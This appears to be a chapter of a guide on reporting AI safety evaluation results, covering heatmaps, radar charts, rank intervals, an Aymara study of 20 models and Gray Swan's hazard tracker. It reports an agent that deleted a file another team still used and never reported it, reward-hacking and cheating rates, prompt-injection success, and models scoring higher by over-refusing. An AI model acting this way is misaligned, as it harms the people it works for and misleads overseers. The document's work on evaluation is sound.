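A gap that puts two models in different bands can also have an unexpected cause. On DistressBench, Claude Fable 5.1 scored 0.716 and Claude Fable 5 scored 0.694, which put them in different bands. But Fable 5 gave blank replies in some conversations, apparently because of a filter, and each blank was scored as zero. On the 668 conversations that both models answered, Fable 5.1 scored 0.023 lower than Fable 5. A buyer whose access doesn't include that filter might therefore prefer Fable 5.

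Conversely, a difference can matter even when a test is too small to detect it. Suppose a new version of model C mishandled 8 of the 400 harmful requests instead of 4. Even on that component alone, the interval for the 1-point difference would be −0.7 to 2.7 without pairing. The evaluator would need about 2,300 harmful requests for each version to have an 80% chance of detecting such a doubling.

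A buyer shouldn't wait for that test if the extra failures could be severe. The evaluator can read all eight answers in a few minutes. If one contains usable instructions for a weapon, the buyer has a reason to reject the new version even though its rank has not changed.

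## Component heatmaps and what to publish beside the total

Readers can see how models A and B differ only if the evaluator publishes the component scores beside the total. Evaluators often do this with a component heatmap, a table of models by components in which colour shows each value. Colour helps readers find weak results quickly in a large table, but badly chosen colours can mislead them as easily as a rank can.

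### How to build a heatmap

Every column should run in the same direction, so that a darker cell always means a better result. For instance, the evaluator can show the share of attacks resisted rather than the share that succeeded. But this makes differences between low failure rates hard to see. Model C handles 99% of the harmful requests safely and model A 96%, so their cells would be nearly the same colour, although A mishandles four times as many. Here the evaluator can print the number of failures in the cell or use narrower colour steps near 100%.

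Colours should also stand for fixed values. Spreadsheet programs usually scale colours from the lowest value in a range to the highest, which is a form of min-max scaling. If the evaluator applied this to each column, B's 78% on tasks would get the same colour as C's 52% on the sensitive requests, because each is the lowest in its column. A model's colours could also change whenever another model joined or left the table. With fixed values, the evaluator can put a colour boundary where a decision changes, such as the floor of 65 in the earlier example.

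People are poor at judging exact values from shades, so each cell needs its number and a confidence interval. Roughly one man in twelve of northern European descent has trouble telling red from green. A single colour that runs from light to dark avoids that problem and stays readable when printed in black and white.

If a model did not take a test, its cell should be labelled "not tested" and have a pattern, such as hatching, that appears nowhere on the colour scale. On a scale from white to dark blue, an empty white cell looks like a zero. The label should also include the reason, because a model lacking the tools for a test is different from its provider refusing to allow it.

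Columns from the same pillar belong side by side. Row order needs more thought, because readers tend to take the top row for the winner. If the evidence supports separate bands, the evaluator can put the better band first and list models alphabetically within each band.

### The four models in one table

The rows below run from the most cautious model to the most willing, because the tests don't divide the four invented models into separate bands and alphabetical order would happen to match their ranking by total. The figures are percentages with 95% Wilson intervals, which differ slightly from those given by the usual formula.

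| Model | Safety: harmful requests handled safely | Safety: injected instructions resisted | Usefulness: sensitive requests answered | Usefulness: tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C | █ 99 (97–100) | █ 94 (90–97) | ░ 52 (46–58) | ▓ 85 (82–88) |
| A | █ 96 (94–98) | █ 90 (85–93) | ▒ 70 (64–75) † | ▓ 80 (76–83) |
| B | ▓ 88 (84–91) | ▓ 82 (76–87) | ▓ 86 (81–90) | ▒ 78 (74–81) |
| D | ▒ 68 (63–72) † | ░ 60 (53–67) † | █ 95 (92–97) | █ 93 (90–95) |

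█ 90 or more; ▓ 80 to 89; ▒ 65 to 79; ░ below 65. † The interval includes the floor of 65.

C and D each have two of the darkest cells, on opposite sides of the table, and one of the lightest. B has no cells in either shade. The dagger matters because the shading changes abruptly from one class to the next. D's 60 and 68 fall in different classes, but the evidence doesn't settle whether either score is above or below the floor.

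The totals of 84.0 and 83.5 are close, but the table also shows that B mishandled three times as many harmful requests as A, while A left more than twice as many sensitive requests unanswered. These two differences and the gap on injected instructions remain significant after Holm's correction for the four components, even without pairing. The 2-point gap on tasks is not significant, and neither is the difference between the totals.

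### Why the area of a radar chart misleads

A radar chart plots a model's score for each component on a separate axis, with all the axes running outwards from one centre. Lines join the scores into a polygon. The chart is popular because uneven scores produce a visibly lopsided shape. But readers also notice the polygon's size, which has no sensible meaning.

If every score on a radar chart doubles, the chart's area becomes four times as large, so differences look bigger than they are. The area also depends on which components are next to each other. With four axes, it is half the product of two sums, one for each pair of opposite scores. In the order used in the table above, harmful requests are opposite sensitive requests, and injected instructions are opposite tasks.

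Evaluators often start the axes above zero to spread the results out. The table shows the areas for A and B, in squared points, when the same four axes start at 50 and are arranged in two different orders.

| Order around the chart | A | B |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful, injected, sensitive, tasks | 2,310 | 2,220 |
| Harmful, sensitive, injected, tasks | 2,150 | 2,240 |

A has the larger polygon in the first order and B in the second, although there is no good reason to prefer either order. Radar charts also have little room for intervals, and a missing test leaves a gap in the outline. If a chart is needed, dots on parallel lines show the components better. In 1984 the statisticians William Cleveland and Robert McGill found in experiments that people judge positions along a common scale more accurately than areas.

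### Twenty models and ten domains

*Policy-Grounded Safety Evaluation of 20 Large Language Models* (Contreras, 2025), a study from the startup Aymara, includes a heatmap of this kind and a statistical test of the totals. The models it evaluated are now old, but the study shows how much the choice of test matters.

Contreras wrote ten safety policies, such as a ban on helping with illegal activities. Aymara's tool turned each one into 25 prompts designed to provoke a violation, and the 20 models answered them in May and June 2025. The same proprietary model that wrote the prompts graded the answers as safe or unsafe. A second AI system found inconsistent grading for 24 of the 250 prompts, so Contreras dropped them. A human rater checked 226 answers, one in twenty, and agreed with the grader on 93% of them.

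The average over all models and domains was 73.2%. Claude Haiku 3.5 had the highest average, 86.2%, and Cohere's Command R the lowest, 52.4%. The heatmap, colored from red (less safe) to green (safer), shows that the overall average describes few of the results well. The models averaged 95.7% on misinformation but 24.3% on privacy and impersonation, where Haiku 3.5 scored highest with only 45.5%. Command R scored 90.9% on misinformation despite having the lowest overall average.

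Scores in the privacy column may reflect the policy as much as the models. One prompt asked for a few lines of lyrics, presented as coming from Adele's next album. Amazon's Nova Premier wrote some and noted that it had invented them, and the grader marked the response as safe. Gemini 2.5 Pro described its lyrics as allegedly leaked from a private listening session, and the grader marked that response as unsafe. Contreras acknowledges that developers may regard such requests as creative or satirical. A buyer who shares that view would give the privacy column little weight.

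Each cell also rests on few prompts. Haiku's 45.5% is 10 safe answers out of 22, with a Wilson interval of 27% to 65%. Because the study counted refusals as safe and did not test for over-refusal, the apology program would have scored 100% in every domain.

#### Were the domains independent repeats?

Contreras compared the models with a one-way analysis of variance, which divides the variation between the models' average scores by the variation among the scores within each model. The ratio, F, should be close to 1 if the models are equally good. It was 1.68 (p = 0.04), which suggests that they were not all equally good. But when Contreras compared each pair with Tukey's method, which corrects for testing all 190 pairs, none differed significantly. The results are compatible, because there can be enough evidence that some models differ without enough to identify which ones.

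The choice of test explains the lack of significant pairs better than the reason Contreras gives, which is the small sample of ten domain scores per model. A one-way analysis treats the ten scores as independent repeats of one measurement. But all 20 models were tested on the same ten domains, and all of them did worse on privacy than on misinformation. The test counted that shared difference in difficulty as chance error, much as an unpaired comparison of two models ignores that both answered the same items.

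The published averages and standard deviations are enough to repeat the calculation with the domains as blocks, which extends a paired comparison to many models. Differences between domains make up about three quarters of what the original test treated as error. Removing them raises F from 1.68 to about 6.4. The gap two models need for a significant difference falls from about 40 points to about 21, and about 30 of the 190 pairs differ by at least that much. Command R, for instance, is significantly worse than each of the first ten models.

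A third version treats the ten domains as fixed and only the choice of prompts as random. It suits a buyer who cares about exactly these ten policies. The table compares all three versions, with each row corrected for testing all pairs.

| What counts as chance error | Gap needed | Rank interval of Claude Haiku 3.5 |
|---|---|---|
| All variation among a model's ten scores | about 40 points | 1 to 20 |
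| What remains after allowing for each domain's difficulty | about 21 | 1 to 14 |
| The choice of prompts within the ten domains | about 12 | 1 to 10 |

The second row suits most readers best because they want to know about policies similar to these ten. However, the method assumes that the error is about equally large in every domain, which is doubtful because the models' scores had a standard deviation of 6.7 points on misinformation and 24.9 on sexually explicit content. It also assumes that the ten policies were drawn at random, which Contreras did not do. The third row is probably too optimistic, because one model wrote all the prompts and some may be near-copies of each other. The top five models, from three companies, are within a point of each other, so first place means little under any of the three rows.

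### A tracker without a total on its front page

The AI security company Gray Swan launched its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* on 1 December 2026. The tracker covers 17 benchmarks and has reports on 78 models. Its front page lists results for each benchmark, without an overall total or intervals.

One benchmark measures reward hacking, in which an agent makes its work look successful without doing the job properly. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes an agent that had to free up space in a shared file store. It deleted a large file that another team was still using and never reported the deletion. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had the lowest rate of reward hacking, 0.8%, and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash had the highest, 62.8%. OpenAI and Anthropic models had the seven lowest rates.

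Google's models do much better on prompt injection, which tests whether a model follows injected instructions. The news site iAfrica reports that Gemini 4 Argon and Gemini 4 Carbon did best, with attackers succeeding within 15 attacks 2.3% and 2.5% of the time. Nvidia's Nemotron 3.5 Super VL did worst at 94.3%, and the Bulgarian site Fakti.bg reports 64.7% for Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro. According to Faisal, the Gemini 4 models cheated in 8.0% to 19.5% of reward-hacking runs. A company whose agent reads messages from strangers and a company whose agent works unsupervised could therefore reasonably choose different models from the same tracker.

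Adding up the columns would be difficult in any case. The four newest reports on the front page contain 8, 16, 9 and 8 results, so averaging the available results would compare models on different tests. The rates also count different things. For chemical and biological misuse, Gray Swan gives the chance that safeguards fail on one attempt, while the prompt-injection figures cover 15 attempts. Gemini 4 Neon's rate for chemical misuse is 5.7%. At that rate, at least one of 15 independent attempts would succeed about 59% of the time. Real attempts aren't independent, but a heatmap with one colour scale for both kinds of rate would still be badly wrong.

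#### What 25 scenarios can support

The reward-hacking rate is the share of runs in which the agent cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios. Faisal describes it as a share of scenarios, which can't be right for the leading model, because its rate of 0.8% would be a fifth of one scenario. Faisal also reports that Gray Swan ran each variant of a scenario five times, and gives an interval for one model, Claude Opus 5.5, whose rate was 4.1% with a range of 1.2% to 7.8%.

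As with repeated prompts, the number of separate scenarios limits the precision of the rate. The uncertainty is greatest if an agent either always or never cheats in a given scenario. Gemini 3.8 Flash's rate of 62.8% would then be uncertain by about 20 points either way, which still leaves it far above GPT-6.2 Astra. The 12-point gap between Gemini and xAI's Grok 4.7, at 50.9%, could then easily be chance, though comparing the two on each scenario might show whether it is.

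The order at the top is uncertain because Opus 5.5's interval starts at 1.2%, close to Astra's 0.8%, and Astra's rate has some error too. By the 3/n rule for results without failures, an agent that cheated in none of the 25 scenarios might still cheat in up to about 12% of similar ones.

A different test of cheating gives quite different results. IT Brew's *This AI safety org is tracking how each AI model ‘cheats’* reports that the Center for AI Safety's CheatBench ranks Claude Opus 5.5 best, with a cheating probability of 11%, and Muse Spark 1.3 second, with 39%. Any OpenAI model on CheatBench must therefore have scored 39% or more, although four OpenAI models did better than Opus 5.5 on Gray Swan's test. The two projects used different tasks and may have tested different versions of the models, so a column headed "cheating" should name the benchmark it uses.

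### The argument for a single rank

Some publishers would still add a ranking to the components. The argument for one has three premises.

1. A buyer must choose one model.
2. Choosing needs an order.
3. The publisher's order is close enough to the buyer's.

The first premise is true of many buyers, though a large firm can send different work to different models. The second is true in a weak sense. A buyer needs to know which model is best for the purpose, but doesn't need to know which model ranks 12th and which ranks 13th.

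The third premise is the one that usually fails. How badly it fails depends on how far the buyer's priorities are from the publisher's. In the four-model example, suppose the publisher weights the two pillars equally and recommends A. The next table shows how many points each buyer loses, by their own weights, if they follow that advice.

| Buyer's weight on safety | Best model for that buyer | Points lost by choosing A |
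|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | D | 9.4 |
| 0.3 | D | 4.6 |
| 0.4 | B | 1.0 |
| 0.5 | A | 0 |
| 0.7 | C | 0.5 |
| 0.9 | C | 2.5 |

The publisher's order is close enough for any buyer whose weight on safety is between 0.40 and 0.75, because following it loses them at most one point, which is less than the chance error in the totals. A games studio with a weight of 0.2 would lose 9.4 points. The third premise is also false for a buyer with a minimum standard, whatever the weights. A clinic that needs at least 80% of sensitive requests answered should not choose model A, which answers 70%, even if a ranking puts it first. When Deniz and colleagues ranked real models under six stakeholder profiles, four different models came first.

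Defenders of rankings make a good point that busy readers will make up a total if the publisher doesn't supply one, and that theirs will probably be worse. A reader of the four-model heatmap might rank the models by counting their darkest cells. A, C and D have two each, and B comes last with none, although it is the only model with no serious weakness. Press coverage of the Frontier Hazard Tracker gives this worry some support. Faisal's headline and opening rank the developers by reward hacking alone, which is one of 17 benchmarks, and the prompt-injection results, on which Google leads, appear near the end.

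This is a reason to publish a total, but a total doesn't have to come with a bare rank. Another option is to let readers set the weights. Pielke's *Coming Wednesday* announced an index of energy security for the G20 economies that lets readers choose among tens of thousands of possible versions. Adjustable weights would also let a vendor look for the ones that put its own model first, so a publisher who offers them should also provide a fixed default and show how much the order changes as the weights move away from it.

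The other concern is that developers will train towards whatever the publisher ranks. Zico Kolter, Gray Swan's co-founder, hopes they will, and iAfrica reports that he wants the tracker to start a "race to the top". Gray Swan keeps its test items private, and Contreras withheld most of the Aymara prompts, so that developers can't train on the questions themselves. But a developer can still look for an easy way to raise the published number. If refusals count as safe, as they did in the Aymara study, a model can score higher by refusing more. Publishing a separate rank for each benchmark doesn't remove the incentive either, because a developer can concentrate on one and advertise that. Every ranked component therefore needs to be published with a second measure that gets worse if a developer pushes the first too far. For refusal of harmful requests, the second measure is how often the model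 refuses harmless ones.

### A minimum report

An evaluator who publishes a total should publish at least six things with it: the profile, an interval for the total, a rank interval, the range of weights for which the model leads, whether the model meets any floors, and the version and date of the test. The heatmap above shows the profile. The next table shows most of the rest for the four models, using a plain average, fixed anchors of 0 and 100, and a floor of 65 on every component.

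| Model | Total (95% interval) | Rank interval | Leads when the weight on safety is | Floor of 65 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 84.0 (82.0–86.0) | 1 to 3 | 0.467 to 0.65 | undetermined on sensitive requests |
| B | 83.5 (81.4–85.6) | 1 to 3 | 0.364 to 0.467 | passes on all four |
| C | 82.5 (80.6–84.4) | 1 to 4 | above 0.65 | fails on sensitive requests |
| D | 79.0 (76.8–81.2) | 3 to 4 | below 0.364 | undetermined on both safety tests |

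A reader who saw only the first two columns might choose A. The last column shows that only B clearly meets every minimum, which is a reason for a cautious buyer to prefer it. The table is also short enough for a news report to reprint, which partly addresses the concern about busy readers.

The caption should state the formula, the anchors, and any ranges from varying the judge's prompt or the task instructions. The report should also state who paid for the evaluation. According to Faisal, Gray Swan funds its own public evaluations under a written conflict-of-interest policy, but it also sells private evaluations to AI developers. Contreras ran the tests with his own company's product.

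The report has to give the date of the test. The current version of Contreras's paper is dated 1 May 2026, but the tests ran from 21 May to 9 June 2025. A reader who relied on the date on the first page would think the results were almost a year newer than they are.
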